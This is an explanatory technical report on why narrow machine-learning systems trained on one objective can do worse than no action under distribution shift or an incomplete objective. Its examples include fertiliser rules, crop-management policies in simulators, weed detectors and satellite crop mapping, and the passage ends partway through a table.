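# Why narrow machine-learning systems optimised on one objective can destroy value outside their training distribution

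## Narrow objectives, training data and what counts as destroyed value

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many such systems are narrow, meaning their developers trained them for one task or on one restricted kind of data, such as satellite images of American fields or the records of a few hospitals. Training adjusts the system to make a single quantity, its objective, as large or as small as possible. The objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A narrow system can therefore do very well on its objective and still leave people worse off than they would have been without it.

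### The average that training lowers and the average that users bear

Take a program that forecasts a field's harvest from its rainfall, soil and irrigation. Write *x* for those inputs, *y* for the harvest, and *f* for the program, which turns inputs into a forecast. A loss function ℓ measures how bad the forecast is; the gap in tonnes between forecast and harvest will do. The developer has *n* past examples and searches for the *f* with the smallest average loss over them:

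$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the usual justification. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution *P*, then for any given *f* this sample average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over *P*. *P* is the training distribution: the range of situations behind the data, and how often each occurs. But the farmer who relies on the forecasts has fields and seasons with a distribution of their own, *Q*. So there are two averages:

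$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] \qquad\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Training lowers the left-hand average, but the farmer bears the right-hand one. If *P* and *Q* are the same, the two averages are equal. If they differ, there is a distribution shift, and a low left-hand average does not guarantee a low right-hand one.

Sometimes a correction is available, which statisticians call importance weighting. Let *p(x)* and *q(x)* be the densities of input *x* in training and in use. The developer counts each training example *q(x)/p(x)* times: more than once if its kind of field is commoner in use than in training, less than once if it is rarer. Provided the link from inputs to harvest is the same in both places, *p(x)* cancels and the training average turns into the user's:

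$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]=\iint\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Suppose 90% of the training fields are irrigated and 10% depend on rain, and the forecasts miss by 0.2 tonnes on irrigated fields and by 1.2 tonnes on rain-fed ones. The average error on the training fields is 0.30 tonnes. The farmers who buy the program have equal numbers of irrigated and rain-fed fields, so their average error is 0.70 tonnes. Weighting the irrigated training examples by 0.5/0.9 and the rain-fed ones by 0.5/0.1 gives 0.10 plus 0.60, which matches the farmers' average.

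If the training data contain no rain-fed fields, irrigated examples get a weight of 0.5 and the weighted average comes to 0.10, while the farmers still bear 0.70 or more. The ratio is undefined for a rain-fed field because *p(x)* is zero, and there is no rain-fed example to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result, using weights on inputs and outcomes together. Reweighting recovers the user's average exactly when the training data cover every case that arises in use. Otherwise, if the loss is always above zero, it understates that average for every possible *f*.

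In a small demonstration by the same researchers, a classifier had to separate red points from blue ones across four squares, but its training data came only from the two squares on the left. Reweighting still produced a good boundary for one arrangement of the colours but failed completely for another, because the left-hand data don't determine the colours on the right. Two functions that agree on every training example have the same average training loss, even if they disagree everywhere else.

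Reweighting can be unreliable even when the training data include every kind of field. If rain-fed fields made up one training example in a thousand, each would count 500 times, and a few unusual harvests would largely determine the fitted model. Kimura and Hino note that the plain method is numerically unstable, and that estimates of the ratio get much worse as the two distributions move apart. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the literature avoids this problem by assuming either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the developer knows it exactly.

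Developers normally test a model on data they kept back from training. If those data come from the same source as the training data, the test estimates average performance over *P*, and a good score is no evidence of how the model performs on cases that *P* lacks. Performance on those cases can be much worse. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, predicted maize yields for 6,404 field observations in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania, using nine combinations of input features and fitting method. Adjei measured accuracy by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the test set's mean every time. With randomly held-out fields, R² ran from 0.17 to 0.30. When Adjei held out a whole country and trained on the other four, all nine combinations scored below zero, between −0.09 and −0.03.

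Part of that gap comes from how the scores are calculated. With random folds, a model scores higher just by learning that Rwandan fields yield more than Nigerian ones, which is no help in a country absent from the data. Some of what the models learned did carry over, since in each country the best of them beat a forecast that used only the other countries' mean. But a buyer who read only the random-fold score would have had no warning of the gap.

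### Three ways for the world to differ from the training data

"Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change that call for different remedies. The standard classification is based on which part of the joint distribution of *x* and *y* has changed.

A **shift in the inputs**, or covariate shift, changes *p(x)* but does not change *p(y | x)*. The forecasting program above is used on more rain-fed fields than before, but a rain-fed field with a given soil and rainfall still yields the same amount. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained on daytime pictures and used at night. The *q(x)/p(x)* formula corrects only covariate shift.

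A **shift in how common each outcome is**, or label shift, changes *p(y)* while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. Suppose a leaf-blight detector is trained on fields where one plant in twenty is sick, and then an epidemic raises that to eight in twenty. Sick leaves look the same as before, but the detector is still calibrated to the old rate, so it will miss too many of them. Adjei blames something close to this for the failures across borders, because mean yields ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. Those figures show that yields differed between the countries, but not that fields with equal yields look alike from space in both, which strict label shift would require.

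A **shift in how inputs relate to outcomes**, or concept shift, changes *p(y | x)*, so two fields with identical inputs now have different results. A common cause is an unmodelled variable, which affects the outcome but is missing from the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes such shifts as prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, the same soil reading may mean that one crop needs fertiliser and another does not. If the crop is not among the inputs, no function of the inputs can be right for both.

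Real cases mix these. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a released crop-mapping model, unchanged, on 37 sites in 12 countries. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 satellite samples from the United States. Mean accuracy was 0.65 in the United States and 0.40 in Europe. When the researchers kept the location fixed and changed only the image dates, accuracy fell sharply whenever the dates missed the local growing season, so geography alone may not explain the gap. The model received no date or coordinates as input, which made the calendar an unmodelled variable.

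The model's stated confidence stayed high. Between 12% and 51% of each affected scene carried a confident label that was almost always wrong. Unlike the confidence score a user would normally look at, a slower check did detect the shift in all eight comparisons. This check reruns the model with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

### Two routes to harm

In every case so far, the system's output was wrong. The model forecast the wrong yield, or the map showed the wrong crop. We call this route *wrong prediction*. More data from the new place would reveal the errors and may well fix them.

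An *incomplete objective* can also cause harm, even without distribution shift. The system predicts accurately and achieves what its developers asked for, but the objective leaves out something people value. Adding data or reweighting examples does not help, because neither adds the missing quantity to the loss, and a held-out test scored on the same objective cannot reveal the omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which pursuing such an objective far enough leaves people worse off than at the start.

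Fertiliser illustrates how an objective can omit a cost, because economists already write that cost as a single term. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* defines the net benefit of nitrogen as crop revenue minus fertiliser costs, fixed costs and the cost of pollution. Both the best rate for society and the best rate for the farm can be calculated correctly from this definition, but the farm's calculation leaves out the cost of pollution.

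### An invented example: a fertiliser rule moves from maize to groundnut

The figures in this example are invented. A program learns from maize trials when to apply nitrogen fertiliser. Its objective is the extra harvest minus the cost of the fertiliser, both measured in tonnes of grain per hectare. Fertiliser costs 0.4 tonnes and adds 2.0 tonnes of maize, so the program recommends it for a gain of 1.6 tonnes.

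A neighbour then uses the program on groundnut (peanut), a legume. The UGA Peanut Team's *GA Peanut Production Quick Reference Guide* (2025) explains that bacteria in the plant's roots supply the nitrogen it needs, so growers can normally do without nitrogen fertiliser. In the example, the fertiliser adds only 0.1 tonnes of crop but still costs the equivalent of 0.4 tonnes, so the neighbour loses the equivalent of 0.3 tonnes.

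Suppose also that nitrogen runoff from each field does 0.5 tonnes' worth of damage to water that other people use. The objective has no term for this damage.

| Crop | Extra harvest | Fertiliser cost | Net gain, as the objective counts it | Water damage | Net gain, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 2.0 | 0.4 | **+1.6** | 0.5 | **+1.1** |
| Groundnut | 0.1 | 0.4 | **−0.3** | 0.5 | **−0.8** |

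The invented numbers are plausible. *Economic incentives to use fertilizer on maize under differing agro-ecological conditions* cites trials in which hybrid maize gave 17 to 26 kg of extra grain per kg of nitrogen, so a gain of 2.0 tonnes would take roughly 80 to 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Groundnut does sometimes need added nitrogen, and the Georgia guide recommends it where the root bacteria fail to establish themselves.

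The loss of 0.3 comes from wrong prediction. The program predicted 1.6 for every field because its data came only from maize fields. If the crop was not an input, this is a concept shift. If it was an input but only took the value "maize", groundnut lies outside the training data, and reweighting the maize trials cannot replace the missing groundnut data.

The water damage comes from the incomplete objective. It also occurred when maize was fertilised, but there it reduced the benefit without cancelling it. Fertilising maize would do more harm than good only if the damage exceeded 1.6 tonnes.

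Actual pollution costs can be large compared with what farmers earn. In *Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain*, Goodkind, Thakrar and colleagues (2023) estimate that nitrogen from maize in the US Midwest does 25.6 billion dollars of damage to health and the environment each year, while farm profits are 4.3 billion. They attribute 65% of the damage to ammonia in the air and 3.6% to nitrate in water, but warn that the water figure could be many times too low. The profit figure covers all the profit from growing maize, not just the extra profit from fertilising it, so the ratio does not apply to the table.

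### The no-action baseline

A system destroys value when using it leads to a worse result, counting everything that matters, than leaving things alone in the same circumstances. The result of leaving things alone is the no-action baseline. In the example, this is the unfertilised field, at zero. Maize stays above it at +1.1 and groundnut falls below it, whichever column one reads.

Destroying value is different from performing less well than in training. Suppose the program is used in a drier district, where fertiliser adds only 1.0 tonne of maize. The gain on the program's own objective drops from 1.6 to 0.6, but the farmers and their neighbours are still 0.1 ahead after counting the water damage. Most published evidence on distribution shift is about drops of this sort. The fall in crop-mapping accuracy from 0.65 to 0.40 is serious, but whether it destroyed any value depends on what people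 did with the maps and what they would have done without them. Studies of crop decisions can test for destroyed value directly. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores crop-management programs on a scale where taking no action is zero, and describes falling below zero as "worse than abstaining".

Some people can end up below the baseline even when the average is above it. If four fifths of a district grows maize and one fifth groundnut, the rule gains 1.22 tonnes per hectare overall before water damage, but every groundnut grower loses. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80 patients in 100 alive, so an objective that counts only survivors scores them equally,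 even though the second treatment kills ten patients who would have lived without it.

They also prove that, under mild conditions on what the user wants, any objective computed only from actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some shift in outcomes, even if the developers retrain the system. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone is likely to encounter such a shift.

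The baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates this from the starting state because the world changes on its own. If drought halves the groundnut harvest, the fair comparison is an unfertilised field in the same drought, not last year's crop.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that doing nothing is not always harmless. In a greenhouse, for example, plants die without watering, so almost any controller does better than doing nothing. It is more useful to compare the controller with the timer or grower's routine it replaced.

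## Crop-management programs moved to crops they were not trained on

Gui and colleagues published a study that closely resembles the invented example of a fertiliser rule moved from maize to groundnut. They trained programs to manage a whole growing season, then scored them on crops missing from the training data. One program, a small neural network, left simulated groundnut fields worse off than no treatment would have. But it also did this on cotton, which was in its training data, so the crop being unfamiliar cannot fully explain the failure.

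### How the programs manage a season

The study uses three crop simulators, DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles, which calculate how a crop grows from the weather, the soil and what the farmer applies. The cross-crop test runs on WOFOST, using a software wrapper described in *WOFOSTGym* (2025) that has parameters for 23 annual crops.

Every ten simulated days, the program picks one of 17 actions. It can do nothing, or it can apply one of four amounts of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water. A rule that maps what the program observes to what it does is called a policy. Here the policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many seasons and training strengthens the choices that earned more of a numerical reward. The reward is the season's profit, measured in kilograms of crop per hectare:

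$$\text{profit}=Y-3.5N-5.5P-2.25K-0.5W$$

*Y* is the harvest; *N*, *P* and *K* are the kilograms of each nutrient applied per hectare; and *W* is irrigation in centimetres. An 80 kg dose of nitrogen therefore has to add 280 kg of harvest to offset its deduction in the formula, and 80 kg of phosphorus has to add 440 kg. The deduction for 20 cm of water is equivalent to only 10 kg of harvest. The formula has no term for damage to soil or water.

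Gui and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. One was a network with two layers of 64 units that takes in numbers and outputs an action. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other was Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, which they also trained by reinforcement learning. Its prompt contains the crop's name, 23 of the crop's traits, the current readings, the available actions, the profit formula, and an instruction to apply an input only if the expected extra harvest is worth more than the input costs. One version of the language model writes a short piece of reasoning before each action, and another answers immediately.

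Both kinds had a training budget of 12,800 simulated seasons. The researchers trained each policy three times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

### Results crop by crop

For the cross-crop test, the researchers divided 1,600 training scenarios equally among 4, 8 or 16 crops. They tested every policy on the same eight crops, with 128 new scenarios per crop. Four of the test crops (cotton, millet, rapeseed and rice) were in all three training sets, and the other four (barley, groundnut, pigeonpea and seed onion) were in none.

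These are the average profits after training on eight crops, in tonnes per hectare:

| Crop | In training data? | No action | Network | Network minus no action | Language model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Yes | 0.05 | −1.37 | **−1.42** | 0.46 |
| Millet | Yes | 0.06 | −0.73 | **−0.79** | 0.35 |
| Rapeseed | Yes | 0.49 | 0.56 | +0.07 | 2.19 |
| Rice | Yes | 2.26 | 2.53 | +0.27 | 4.30 |
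| Barley | No | 0.58 | 1.28 | +0.70 | 2.56 |
| Groundnut | No | 0.05 | −0.96 | **−1.01** | −0.16 |
| Pigeonpea | No | 0.20 | −0.83 | **−1.03** | 0.33 |
| Seed onion | No | 0.87 | 2.16 | +1.29 | 4.21 |

The network did worse than the no-action baseline on cotton, millet, groundnut and pigeonpea, whether it was trained on 4 crops or 16.

The network's average profit on cotton was −1.37 tonnes per hectare. Since a harvest cannot be negative, the profit formula implies that the network applied inputs worth at least 1.37 tonnes per hectare. If all of that were nitrogen, it would come to about 390 kg. A scripted schedule in the same study, drawn from published farming advice, gives cotton at most 80 kg.

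That schedule also did slightly worse than no action on all four of these crops. It applies no nitrogen to groundnut and pigeonpea, because both are legumes, so the phosphorus, potassium and water must have cost more than the extra yield was worth. Groundnut offered very little to gain, since the language model's best average there, after training on four crops, was 0.16 tonnes, only 0.11 above doing nothing. A policy that applies inputs freely can lose a tonne per hectare on such a crop.

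Gui and colleagues label the crop-by-crop figures exploratory because they had not planned to split the results this way. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers make no claim about real farms. A developer of CropGym, another training environment built on WOFOST, told the trade outlet FoodIngredientsFirst that CropGym could not yet simulate fertilising maize, sorghum or millet because of a limitation in WOFOST. The study uses a modified version of WOFOST that may not have this limitation. If it does, the millet row above and the maize experiments below are unreliable.

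### Was the unfamiliar crop to blame?

Three findings suggest that the obvious explanation for the groundnut result, that the network misapplied what it had learned from other crops, is incomplete.

Cotton, which was in the training data, had the largest loss of any crop. As a group, the familiar crops did worse relative to no action than the unfamiliar ones. After training on eight crops, the network was 0.47 tonnes below the no-action baseline on the four familiar crops and 0.01 tonnes below it on the four unfamiliar ones. The familiar crops also had the larger shortfall when the network was trained on either 4 or 16 crops.

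Before any reinforcement learning on crops, the language model did worse on the same four crops than taking no action would have, when it reasoned before acting. This suggests something about those crops in this simulator makes it easy to overspend.

The most telling evidence is that the same network did far better with more thorough training. PPO collects a batch of simulated seasons and then adjusts the network's weights to make the more profitable actions likelier. In the main comparison, it made one such pass over each batch, to match the language model's schedule. When the researchers allowed eight passes over each batch, with the same number of simulated seasons, the averages rose well above the baseline on both groups of crops:

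| Average profit, tonnes per hectare | Four familiar crops | Four unfamiliar crops |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| **Trained on 4 crops:** network, one pass | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Network, eight passes | 2.20 | 1.77 |
| Language model with reasoning | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| **Trained on 8 crops:** network, one pass | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Network, eight passes | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Language model with reasoning | 1.81 | 1.73 |
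| **Trained on 16 crops:** network, one pass | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Network, eight passes | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| Language model with reasoning | 1.96 | 1.83 |

With eight training passes, the network's gain over no action was about as large on unfamiliar crops as on familiar ones. When it had trained on eight crops, the gain was larger on unfamiliar crops, at 1.59 tonnes compared with 1.32 on familiar ones. Much of the one-pass network's failure therefore came from too little training. The eight-pass results are available only as group averages, so the better-trained network may still have lost money on groundnut, with gains on seed onion and barley offsetting the loss.

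These results don't rule out that a network performs worse on a crop because it wasn't trained on it. Measuring that effect would require training one network with groundnut and another without it, then testing both on groundnut. No network here was trained on groundnut, so any effect of unfamiliarity can't be separated from the effect of the crop itself.

A separate test with only one crop shows the effect of distribution shift more clearly. Gui and colleagues trained the one-pass network on chickpea in ordinary weather, then tested it in several kinds of season. It averaged 0.51 tonnes in ordinary seasons, compared with 0.01 for doing nothing, and −0.80 in the coldest seasons. A single eight-pass run fell further, from 2.74 to 1.02, but stayed above the baseline. The language model fell from 2.06 to 0.74. Some of these drops may reflect the fact that chickpeas grow less in the cold. Still,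 the weakly trained one-pass network had only a small margin in ordinary seasons, and the change in weather was enough to turn it into a loss.

Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, tried something similar with wheat in the same simulator. They trained a PPO network on one site near South Dakota, then moved it to a different site, soil and year. After the move, a team of language-model agents with no farm training did substantially better than the network and used a fraction of the fertiliser and water. Each setting covered one site in one year, so this is one example of a failed move and little evidence of how often such moves fail.

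### The network probably did not know which crop it was managing

The language model's prompt includes the crop's name and traits, but the network probably receives nothing that identifies the crop. Gui and colleagues say only that the network reads the simulator's "native state vector". According to the wrapper's documentation, Intelligent Reliable Autonomous Systems' *Environment Configuration*, that vector contains 15 numbers by default, covering the crop's growth stage, the weight of its harvestable part, soil nutrients and moisture, inputs applied so far, the weather and the day. None of them identifies the crop, though the researchers' own code runs between the simulator and the network and could add that information.

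If the policy's inputs did not identify the crop, even perfect training could leave some crops below the baseline. A policy has to treat barley and groundnut alike when their readings are identical, and fertilising both may earn the highest average profit even though it loses money on every groundnut field.

The readings would partly reveal the crop, since crops grow and fill out at different speeds, but by the time those differences appeared the policy may already have spent money on early fertiliser. The missing crop name also can't explain why the one-pass network did worse than no action on average, because the eight-pass network presumably had the same inputs and did much better. It more plausibly explains *which* crops lost money than the size of the overall loss.

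The one-pass results on the four familiar crops also got worse as more crops entered training, from 0.46 to 0.25 to 0.13. This may be because the network had to handle more crops that it could not distinguish. The number of training scenarios per crop also fell, from 400 to 200 to 100, which could also explain the decline.

### Losing seasons behind a good average

On the unfamiliar crops, the language model with reasoning averaged between 1.63 and 1.83 tonnes, against 0.42 for doing nothing. But in a later, exploratory analysis of individual seasons, Gui and colleagues found that **17% of its seasons on familiar crops and 33% on unfamiliar crops ended with a lower result than doing nothing in the same scenario**.

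Most of these losses were smaller than the one-pass network's. In the worst tenth of the language model's seasons, the average loss was between 0.37 and 0.56 tonnes per hectare, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 for the network. The average loss from doing nothing was about zero in its own worst tenth.

Groundnut probably accounts for many of the losing seasons, since the language model's averages there were close to the baseline or below it. But groundnut made up only a quarter of the unfamiliar test seasons. Even if the model had lost in all of them, it would also have had to lose in about one in nine of the barley, pigeonpea and seed onion seasons to reach 33% overall.

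The rise from 17% to 33% may not be due to unfamiliarity alone, because the two groups contain different crops and the loss rate varies greatly by crop. When the researchers trained the model on potato alone and tested it across all kinds of weather, only 2 of 1,920 seasons (about 0.1%) made a loss. For chickpea, trained and tested the same way, 7.9% of seasons did.

The version of the language model that answers without reasoning avoided losses by hardly doing anything. After training on four crops, it matched the no-action results exactly on all eight crops. The training method has the model attempt each scenario four times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. An early dose of fertiliser costs money whether or not it helps, so the model gradually learned to do nothing. Once all four attempts did nothing, they earned the same reward and gave the model nothing more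 to learn from. The software then stopped training, after 13 to 33 of the 200 planned steps. This policy never harms a field, but it misses the 2.4 tonnes that the reasoning version gained on rice.

### Taking away the soil readings

Moving a program to a new crop changes many things at once. A separate experiment used only maize and changed only the information in the prompt, so it is better evidence about the effect of a missing input.

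Gui and colleagues trained the language model with all 15 readings. They then tested it on 128 scenarios under eight versions of the prompt, with the field and the available actions unchanged. To score it, they compared its average return *R* with the returns from no action and from the scripted schedule:

$$\tilde{R}=\frac{R-R_{\text{no action}}}{|R_{\text{schedule}}-R_{\text{no action}}|}$$

Taking no action scores 0 and following the schedule scores 1. A score above 1 is not especially impressive, because the schedule is cautious and the untrained model already scored about 3.

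With the full prompt, the trained model with reasoning scored 5.4. Renaming the readings with synonyms gave 4.9, and replacing their names with letters and a glossary gave 5.0. Removing the weather from the prompt made almost no difference. But removing the four readings for soil nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and moisture **cut the score from 5.4 to 0.94**. That is the average of three training runs, which scored 2.46, 0.67 and −0.30, so one run did worse than leaving the maize alone.

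These four readings show whether the crop needs an input. The study reports one decision from a potato season in which the soil had almost no potassium left, 0.011 kg per hectare, and the model applied 40 kg. That costs the equivalent of 90 kg of potatoes, which may be worth it when potassium is short. Without the reading, the model must guess from indirect signs, such as how much it has already applied, and the application costs the same when the guess is wrong.

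Training also made the model more dependent on the soil readings. Without them, the untrained model fell from 3.07 to 1.39. It did better on average than the trained model, although one of the three trained runs beat it. The researchers removed the readings only at test time, so the result applies most directly to a farm where a sensor fails or nobody tests the soil. A model trained without those readings might have learned to be more careful.

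### Moving to other equipment and other simulators

A policy can also perform poorly when a farm offers familiar inputs in a new combination. One set of language models trained on maize farms that could either apply nutrients or irrigate, but not both. On a farm with both nitrogen and water, these models scored 0.44 below the untrained model on average. Another set, which had trained with nitrogen and water together, scored 0.29 above it. A policy may therefore need practice with inputs in combination. However, the simulator treats any nutrient or water the farm cannot supply as unlimited, so changing the equipment also changed what limited the crop.

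Moving between simulators produced a similar pattern. Gui and colleagues trained a language model on maize in one simulator and tested it in the other two, for all six possible moves. In four of them it scored lower than the same model before any training, in every run. These are the results for the version with reasoning, on the scale where no action is 0 and that simulator's scripted schedule is 1:

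| Tested in | Untrained model | Trained in WOFOST | Trained in DSSAT | Trained in Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOFOST | 2.33 | 2.99 | **2.13** | **1.94** |
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Cycles | 0.98 | **0.89** | **0.85** | 1.08 |

Scores in bold are lower than the untrained model's. The two moves into DSSAT look like improvements only because the untrained model failed to write its answers in the required format there. The software treated every failed answer as "do nothing", so the untrained model scored exactly zero.

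In all six moves, the trained models still did better than taking no action, so training made them less useful but did not destroy value. The cause is also unclear, because the simulators differ in their growth equations, readings, action sizes and locations. Cycles does not offer irrigation for maize, so a model trained there had never practised irrigating before it moved to WOFOST. Some of the trained models also gave unreadable answers in DSSAT, in one run on 91% of decisions.

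One model was trained on all three simulators together, but not on their profit tasks. It still achieved about 86% of the gain of a model trained specifically on the DSSAT profit task when tested on that task. On the WOFOST and Cycles profit tasks, it performed slightly worse on average than the untrained model.

### New prices and new objectives did much less damage

The policies in the study also handled some shifts well. In one test on Cycles, a program chose between maize and soybean each year for 19 years, aiming for the highest total revenue. The researchers trained it on moderate prices and tested it with unusually high maize or soybean prices. In every scenario, no trained policy, including the one-pass network, did worse than the no-action baseline, which here meant planting maize at the earliest date every year. This task was more forgiving than the fertiliser one because revenue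 does not subtract input costs, so the program could not lose money by overspending.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a test in which the objective changed. Gui and colleagues trained the language model with reasoning on maize yield alone, with no penalty for using fertiliser or water. They then prompted it to aim for profit, careful use of water, or careful use of nutrients instead. The model beat its untrained version on all three in every run, and its average profit score was 4.8 on the scale where the scripted schedule scores 1. A second model, trained on yield, profit and water together, scored only 0.55 to 0.67 higher on each of these three objectives. Training on a narrow objective therefore did not prevent the model from taking costs into account, at least when the prompt stated them. The PPO network has no input for the objective, so it would have continued to optimise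 for the old one.

But the new objectives were not very different from yield. The formula for careful water use makes this clear. With *y* as the harvest relative to a reference harvest and *W* as irrigation in millimetres, it is:

$$R_{\text{water}}=y-0.10\,\frac{W}{500}-4\max(0,\,0.80-y)^2-2\max\!\left(0,\,\frac{W}{500}-1\right)^2$$

Using 500 mm of water lowers the score by only 0.10, while a harvest of almost nothing lowers it by more than 2 through the third term. Doing nothing therefore scores −2.23, and most of the available improvement comes from growing a decent crop, which the model had already learned to do. The nutrient objective has the same penalty for a poor harvest. A harder test would give the model an objective that rewards a much smaller harvest than the one it learned to produce.

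## Image systems that recognise crops and weeds in unfamiliar fields

The crop-management programs read soil moisture and growth stage directly from a simulator. On a real farm, software often has to identify plants from images, and the damage a mistake causes depends on what the machine does next. Some mechanical hoes have blades that work between the plants in a row and pull back when a camera detects a crop plant, so they cut down any crop plant the software misses.

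Allmendinger, Peteinatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-Based Object Detectors* that a hoe that fails to recognise 20% of the crop plants reduces the yield by 20%. The same error does little harm when a sprayer uses a selective herbicide, which kills weeds but spares the crop. The 20% loss is reasoned rather than measured in the field, and it holds only if the hoe cuts every crop plant it fails to recognise and the surviving plants don't grow larger to fill the gaps.

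The researchers in that study trained detectors on photographs of three crops and 13 weeds from one German research station, then tested them on other photographs from the same station. With the weeds grouped into two broad classes, the four detectors with detailed results found 76–78% of the maize plants, 74–76% of the sunflowers and 67–69% of the wheat. Some test plants may have appeared in the training photographs at another stage of growth, so the detectors would probably do worse on a new farm.

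A farmer could set the hoe to spare anything that might be a crop plant, but it would then leave more weeds standing. The main score usually reported for detectors is little help in choosing that setting, because it averages over all classes and gives weeds as much weight as crops. An unweeded field, the no-action baseline, also loses yield, so a hoe that cuts a fifth of the crop destroys value only where the weeds would have caused a smaller loss.

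### A weed detector moved between cotton and soybean

Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, tested how well a weed detector works when it is moved to a field with a different crop. They filmed weedy cotton fields from a drone at 25 feet, following the protocol of an earlier soybean dataset from the same part of Mississippi. They cut the pictures into squares, which gave 5,706 cotton images and 1,628 soybean images. They also used two public datasets, one of low-altitude drone pictures and one of weeds in cotton photographed from the ground.

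The detector draws a box around each weed. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the weeds and raises fewer false alarms.

| Trained on → used on | Trained on the new field's own data | Moved unchanged | Best adaptation without labels | 5 labelled images | 25 labelled images |
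|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 76.8 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 66.7 | **80.0** |
| Ground-level cotton → soybean | 76.8 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 40.9 | **65.4** |
| Soybean → cotton | 37.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | **9.4** |

The cotton detector lost 19 points on soybean, even with the same region, flying height and filming method. Most other tests across datasets gave single-digit scores. Prabhakar and colleagues note that results were better between datasets with the same weed species or with weeds that appeared similar in size in the images.

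The researchers tried two ways of adapting a detector with unlabelled pictures of the new field. In self-distillation, a slowly updated copy of the detector marks the weeds in the new pictures, and the detector trains on those marks. In adversarial alignment, a second network is trained to identify which field a picture came from, while the detector is trained to produce features that prevent this. On the move from cotton to soybean, both methods did worse than the unadapted detector, with scores of 50.3 and 42.8. Self-distillation helped on some other moves, and raised the soybean detector's score on the ground-level photographs from 18.8 to 36.9. Both methods ran on default settings, so better tuning might have improved them.

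Labelling 25 pictures of the soybean field worked much better. The cotton detector then did about as well as one trained on the whole soybean training set. But this approach used more than 25 labelled pictures in total, because the researchers used a separate set from the new field to decide which version of each detector to keep. They did the same for the unlabelled methods, so those used some labels too.

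When the soybean detector was tried on cotton, 25 labels barely helped. Training on the full cotton set raised its score to 35.1, close to the 37.4 of a detector trained on cotton from the start. Cotton was evidently a harder target, and a farmer can't know beforehand whether a new field will be more like the soybean or the cotton.

If a sprayer relies on such a detector, the weeds it misses survive as they would have without spraying, and false alarms waste herbicide. Poor detection in a new field therefore mostly reduces the benefit of spraying, whereas a hoe that fails to recognise the crop can destroy it.

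### The same place on different dates

Kolluru and colleagues separated the effect of place from that of time of year in their test of the Prithvi crop-mapping model. The model uses three satellite images taken on different dates to assign each 30-metre square of land to one of 13 classes, such as maize, winter wheat or forest. It needs all three because many crops look alike on any one day and differ mainly in when they turn green and ripen. Its mean accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe.

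For eight of the places, the researchers made two maps of the same land in the same year, one using images timed to the local growing season and the other using images from outside it.

| Site | Accuracy, in season → off season | Mean confidence | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → **0.36** | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → **0.10** | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
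| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → **0.56** | 0.66 → 0.64 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → **0.23** | 0.57 → 0.52 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → **0.43** | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → **0.19** | 0.62 → 0.61 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → **0.53** | 0.59 → 0.56 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → **0.48** | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

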